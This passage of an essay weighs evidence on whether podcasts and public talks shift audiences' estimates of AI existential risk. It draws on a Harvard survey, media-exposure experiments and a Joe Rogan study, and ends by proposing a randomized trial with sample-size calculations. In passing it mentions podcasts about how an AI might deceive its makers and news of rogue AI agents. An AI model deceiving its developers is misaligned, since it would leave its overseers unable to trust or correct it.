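The closest thing to a podcast episode whose effect was measured was a live event. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and the AI safety community, including that language models might be easier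 to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The format, about an hour with a worried guest and a well-prepared host, is similar to what AXRP and 80,000 Hours publish.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely audience members thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

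| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the contrast on Doom Debates between the newcomer Michael Levitt and the veteran Robin Hanson. But the top row is nine people, who each moved up by about one of the seven answer choices. Only one person in the room reported having heard nothing of the argument before, and 57 percent of the 89 had put the risk at 40 percent or higher before Soares spoke. (In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered 5 percent to a similar question that didn't mention unimpeded companies.) The event mostly reached people who had already heard the argument, and many of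 them already accepted it.

It is harder to say whether doubters changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares found that a person's first estimate didn't significantly predict whether it would change, so people who started with low estimates were not clearly less likely to change them. This is weak evidence because the audience included so few doubters.

The study has other limits. No comparison group answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise would shrink from about 6 points to about 4. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. One of the two researchers was also the speaker.

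Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. The result is also consistent with the inflated confidence that Nguyen warns about, since the newcomers heard one expert make the case while a moderator relayed the objections.

### Shorter messages about AI risk

Brief messages also seem to have an effect, at least by people's own accounts. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, 21 percent of them "much more", and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Those figures probably overstate the change. People who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher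 hopes for, and asking whether they are more concerned is not the same as measuring their concern before and after.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts before and after they read excerpts from AI safety writing, and found a much smaller effect. The experts liked the readings, especially an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They became slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The result resembles the bottom rows of the Harvard table, presumably because people who work on AI have heard versions of the argument before.

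The messages that move people to act may differ from those that change their estimates of the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and seeing nothing of their own lives in a story about extinction. The ranking doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to persuade, because someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still be readier to phone a politician about a chatbot that talks to children. It is still discouraging for a show such as For Humanity, which wants non-experts to act.

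In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31.2 percent of respondents disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent (about 11 percent of all respondents) said other priorities were more important, by a wide margin the most common reason. A three-hour podcast on how an AI might deceive its makers doesn't address that objection.

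The ethics researchers complain that talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found no such effect on what people worry about. This is evidence against one strong form of the complaint, but it does not show whether governments and donors, who have limited money and time, behave as individual readers do.

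### Paying people to follow the other side

Experiments on political media are larger and better controlled, and two of them are often cited in arguments about echo chambers. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), a team led by the sociologist Christopher Bail paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the opposing party's side.

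| | Fox News viewers | Twitter users |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 763 people, overwhelmingly strong conservatives, average age 54 | 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week |
| Usual habit | 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week | Their own choice of accounts |
| Randomization | 304 paid, 459 unpaid | Separate experiments for each party |
| Payment | $15 an hour | $11 to follow the account, and up to $18 for weekly surveys |
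| What they got | CNN for four weeks before the 2020 election, 5.8 hours a week on average | 24 reposted messages a day for a month in late 2017 |
| Check on attention | Quizzes about the programs | Questions about the messages, and a picture of an animal to identify |

According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, Fox viewers in the paid group were 6 points more likely than those in the unpaid group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that warmth toward Donald Trump fell by 3 points on their scale, with no effect on how people voted for president. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, according to Lempinen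 (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

When the payments ended, most participants went back to Fox. Three days later, the two groups still differed clearly on the pandemic and on election security. After two months, Lempinen reports, the viewers had returned almost completely to their earlier habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many effects seemed to have dissipated.

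In the Twitter experiment, Republicans moved in the opposite direction. Those invited to follow a liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight moving a full point. That is 0.11 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Among the small group who could answer every question about the messages, the estimate was 0.60 points. Democrats who followed a conservative account became very slightly more liberal, but chance could easily explain that. Bail and colleagues didn't survey anyone after the month of payments, so we don't know whether the Republicans' views later moved back.

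The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Bail and colleagues measured general policy opinions, and the Fox viewers barely moved on those. They moved on specific matters that CNN had covered and Fox had not. The remaining conflict is that the Republicans on Twitter moved away from the other side, while the Fox viewers did not move or came slightly closer.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. CNN replaced some Fox viewing, so the paid viewers heard less from their own side, while Twitter users saw the new messages on top of their usual ones. An hour of television also gives people time to follow a report, whereas a reposted message often contains only a politician's conclusion. The liberal account reposted messages from elected officials, media organizations and opinion leaders, and Bail and colleagues suspect that dislike of elites may have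 contributed. They couldn't identify the mechanism, and they didn't rule out that people had simply reacted to seeing more politics. Broockman and Kalla also randomized only people who said they were willing to watch CNN, while the Twitter estimate of 0.12 includes the 43 percent of Republicans who turned down the invitation.

A critic's two-hour interview on 80,000 Hours is more like an evening of CNN than a stream of reposts, because the guest can give reasons and listeners hear facts their usual sources may have left out. Based on this evidence, we expect regular listeners to learn something from such an interview and shift a little on specific points, but keep their main view. The shift might fade if the next 29 guests are worried about AI. A skeptic who follows a well-known AI safety advocate's account and sees warnings every day is more like the people in the Twitter experiment, and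 could become more skeptical.

### Hosts whom people choose

Participants in both experiments were paid, unlike ordinary podcast listeners. Rob Wiblin's subscribers listen to him for three hours because they like him, and after a year they may trust him as they would a friend. Short experiments with strangers' voices therefore probably miss much of a podcast's influence on its regular audience.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing real habits. Between August and December 2024, the researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to start following five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Depending on their group, participants were recommended creators who mostly, seldom or never discussed politics. Participants found the creators who seldom discussed politics more informative and trustworthy, and those creators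 had more effect per political video. The researchers say that following creators moved people more than campaign outreach or partisan media usually does.

For AI risk, the result favors general-interest shows. An hour on AI from a host who mostly talks about food or football might persuade more listeners than an hour from Liron Shapira, whose conclusion everyone knows in advance. General-interest audiences may also have more varied opinions. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), a preprint covering 36,659 episodes of leading American podcasts, reports that audiences divide more by their taste for masculine or feminine entertainment than by political ideology. If they also divide more by taste than by views on AI, a popular comedy podcast has doubters among its listeners whom AXRP doesn't reach.

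The best evidence on long conversations comes from a study of Joe Rogan, who hosts the largest American talk podcast and commentates for the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a martial arts league. In *The Joe Rogan Effect*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026) found that when the league held an event in a city, young men there searched for Rogan more and spent more time on his episodes. They used these increases as a natural experiment, comparing young men with women and older people in the same places. Up to 2020, when Rogan spoke well of Bernie Sanders, the events led more young men to vote in Democratic primaries in which Sanders was running. In 2024, when Rogan favored Trump, the events led more young men to vote in Republican primaries with Trump on the ballot. Car races and boxing matches had no such effect.

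Much the same audience thus moved left and then right with its host, which is hard to explain by listeners choosing a show they already agreed with. Rogan made few political remarks, scattered through long stretches about other things, and Ash and colleagues think they persuaded people because the entertainment around them had earned listeners' trust. The study isn't a randomized trial, and voting for a candidate is a smaller step than accepting that AI might kill everyone. It also concerns the host's own views, and a safety researcher who spends an hour as Rogan's guest gets only part of that trust. This may be why Sam Harris's public pledge brought so many people to effective altruism, while ordinary guest appearances have little visible effect.

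Long audio can also polarize people. *Competing for Attention* (2022) compares Americans in counties with more and less exposure to one talk-radio show. Exposure made no difference to how conservative people were on average. But Republicans in high-exposure counties held stronger conservative views, while Democrats there were less likely to agree with conservative views. If a one-sided podcast about AI worked the same way, it would make worried listeners more worried and skeptics more skeptical, and a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

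### Does hosting a critic weaken the case?

A host who wants to persuade has a reason to leave critics out. Listeners who hear only reasons to worry have less reason to doubt the case, so a one-sided episode might win over more of them right after listening. There is limited evidence on whether it does, which is a separate question from whether the host owes listeners both sides.

The closest experiment, *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), used 18 AI-generated podcast episodes on six disputed statements, such as "Obesity is a disease" and "Abortion should be legal". For each statement, one episode supported it, one opposed it and one balanced the two sides. Each of the 483 participants heard an episode and read a page of search results with the same slant, and half of them heard the episode first. They rated their agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale at the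 start, between the two and at the end.

People who heard the podcast first changed their views more than people who read first. Views on abortion, guns and immigration changed less than views on milder topics such as obesity and cell phone radiation. Participants who got material against the statement were less likely to change their views, particularly when the second source repeated that position. "Against" refers to the statement, not the participant's own opinion, so someone who already thought obesity was not a disease and heard an episode saying the same counts as having received opposing material.

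The experiment therefore doesn't show that one-sided audio persuades people who disagree better than balanced audio does. It also split participants among twelve combinations of order, slant and topic, with only about 40 people in each. The effect of order may be more useful for AI safety. If it holds for that subject, people who first hear the argument on a podcast will change their views more than people who have already read about it. But participants didn't know these hosts and had no loyalty to them.

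The Harvard event was two-sided in that the moderator raised objections and the speaker answered them. The audience's estimates still rose, but without a second audience that heard the talk alone, we can't tell whether the objections helped or hurt. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate points such as the one about language models. If so, raising a good objection does reduce agreement somewhat, mostly among people who can judge it.

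Omitting objections also risks losing listeners' trust when they later hear those objections elsewhere. Picot reports that after a month of CNN, the paid Fox viewers agreed less, by 0.20 standard deviations, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of CNN didn't improve, but they seem to have concluded that their usual channel had kept things from them. A listener who learned about AI risk entirely from one podcast could react the same way on first hearing Arvind Narayanan's argument that even very capable AI might spread slowly, and wonder why the host had never mentioned it.

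Inviting critics onto a podcast could also do some good even if they persuade no one. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that partisans rarely see the other side's news outlets and dislike them because of negative, inaccurate stereotypes, so contact that contradicts those stereotypes can improve their opinion. If the same holds for podcasts, a safety audience that hears Emily Bender argue her case for two hours may trust ethics researchers more, even if it rejects everything she says. An audience that hears only clips and jokes about her wouldn't get that chance. The same applies to Bender's own listeners hearing Max Tegmark.

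### A trial that would answer the question

An economics student on the board of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative asked for $14,800 on Manifund to measure what AI safety videos do to their viewers. The project would refine Chen and Abramovitch's quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. The student planned to hold eight 90-minute watch parties in Berkeley, with ten people each, to see whether figures such as click rates correspond to curiosity and learning. Three trained raters would score comments and transcripts, and four experts would check the scoring rules. A February 2026 copy of the project page contains only the proposal, and no results seem to have appeared since.

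The project would not have settled whether the videos persuade outsiders, even if it had been completed. The plan includes no comparison group, and Berkeley students who come to watch AI safety videos are unlikely to be typical doubters. Even if the organizer had split the 80 viewers at random into two groups, the study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.63 standard deviations, nearly six times the 0.11 that Bail and colleagues found in the Twitter experiment.

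A better trial would start with adults who listen to podcasts but don't follow a specialist show, and would recruit a large share of them because they doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Everyone would answer questions about AI and then listen to three two-hour episodes over a month. Chance would decide who heard what:

| Group | What its members hear |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Three interviews about other subjects |
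| Worried guests only | The same host interviewing three researchers who fear a catastrophe |
| Guests and critics | The same host and researchers, with a critic who gets half the time |

Using one host and one length for all three keeps the groups comparable in everything but the argument. The comparison group is needed because opinions shift with the news. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, people who followed creators with no political content became more conservative over the autumn, apparently because right-leaning material was increasing. Researchers running a trial through the summer of 2026 without a comparison group would have attributed any effect of the stories about rogue AI agents to their podcast.

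Before the assignment, the researchers would also ask each person to pick from a list the show they would most like to hear, and people in a fourth group could then listen to the show they had picked. *Partisan Media Can Reduce Political Polarization* introduced a design of this kind, which combines free choice with forced exposure. This design would address the main weakness of assigned listening by showing whether people who would choose an AI safety podcast react differently from people who would hear one only if paid. When the payments ended, the researchers would leave the show in participants' podcast apps and record who kept listening.

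The main outcome would be the probability question from Harvard, answered with a number instead of a range. Everyone should answer it at the start, at the end of the month and three months after the last payment, even those who think their view hasn't changed. *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration* (2022), an experiment with audio recordings, had its 2,507 participants answer the original policy question again only if they said that a recording had changed their view, so it could have missed anyone whose view shifted a little without their noticing.

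How many people this takes depends on the smallest effect worth finding. The usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. Bail and colleagues had final answers from about three quarters of the people who took their first survey, so the last column assumes that a quarter drop out.

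| Smallest effect to detect | Comparable to | People per group at the end | Total to recruit for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | The Fox viewers' loss of trust in Fox | about 390 | about 1,560 |
| 0.11 | The Republicans on Twitter | about 1,300 | about 5,200 |
| 0.055 | Half of that | about 5,200 | about 20,800 |

The middle row is a sensible target for testing whether the podcast changes anyone's opinion. Testing whether a critic makes an episode more or less persuasive would take something closer to the bottom row, since the two AI groups would probably differ less from each other than from the comparison group. Adjusting for people's first answers would cut the required sample sizes by about half if first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for a settled opinion.

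Doubters matter most here, and a firm result about them would require all 5,200 people in the middle row to be doubters. If 31.2 percent of the public still disagrees that extinction from AI should be a global priority, finding that many would take a short screening survey of about 16,700 people. At the $15 an hour that Broockman and Kalla paid, six hours of listening per doubter would cost about $468,000, nearly three times the cost of the AI 2027 video. Using participants' first answers to halve the sample would reduce that to about $235,000. That seems affordable if, as the student wrote in the Manifund proposal, funders spend millions on AI safety communication.

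Belief shouldn't be the only outcome measured. Participants could also take a quiz on the strongest argument against catastrophic risk, with correct answers written by the critics, and rate how far they trust AI safety researchers, ethics researchers and skeptics. The quiz would test whether people learned anything from hearing a critic, and the trust ratings would test for an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. If people who had heard the debates could explain the critics' case but trusted the critics less than the comparison group did, the show would be informing its audience while making it less open to critics.
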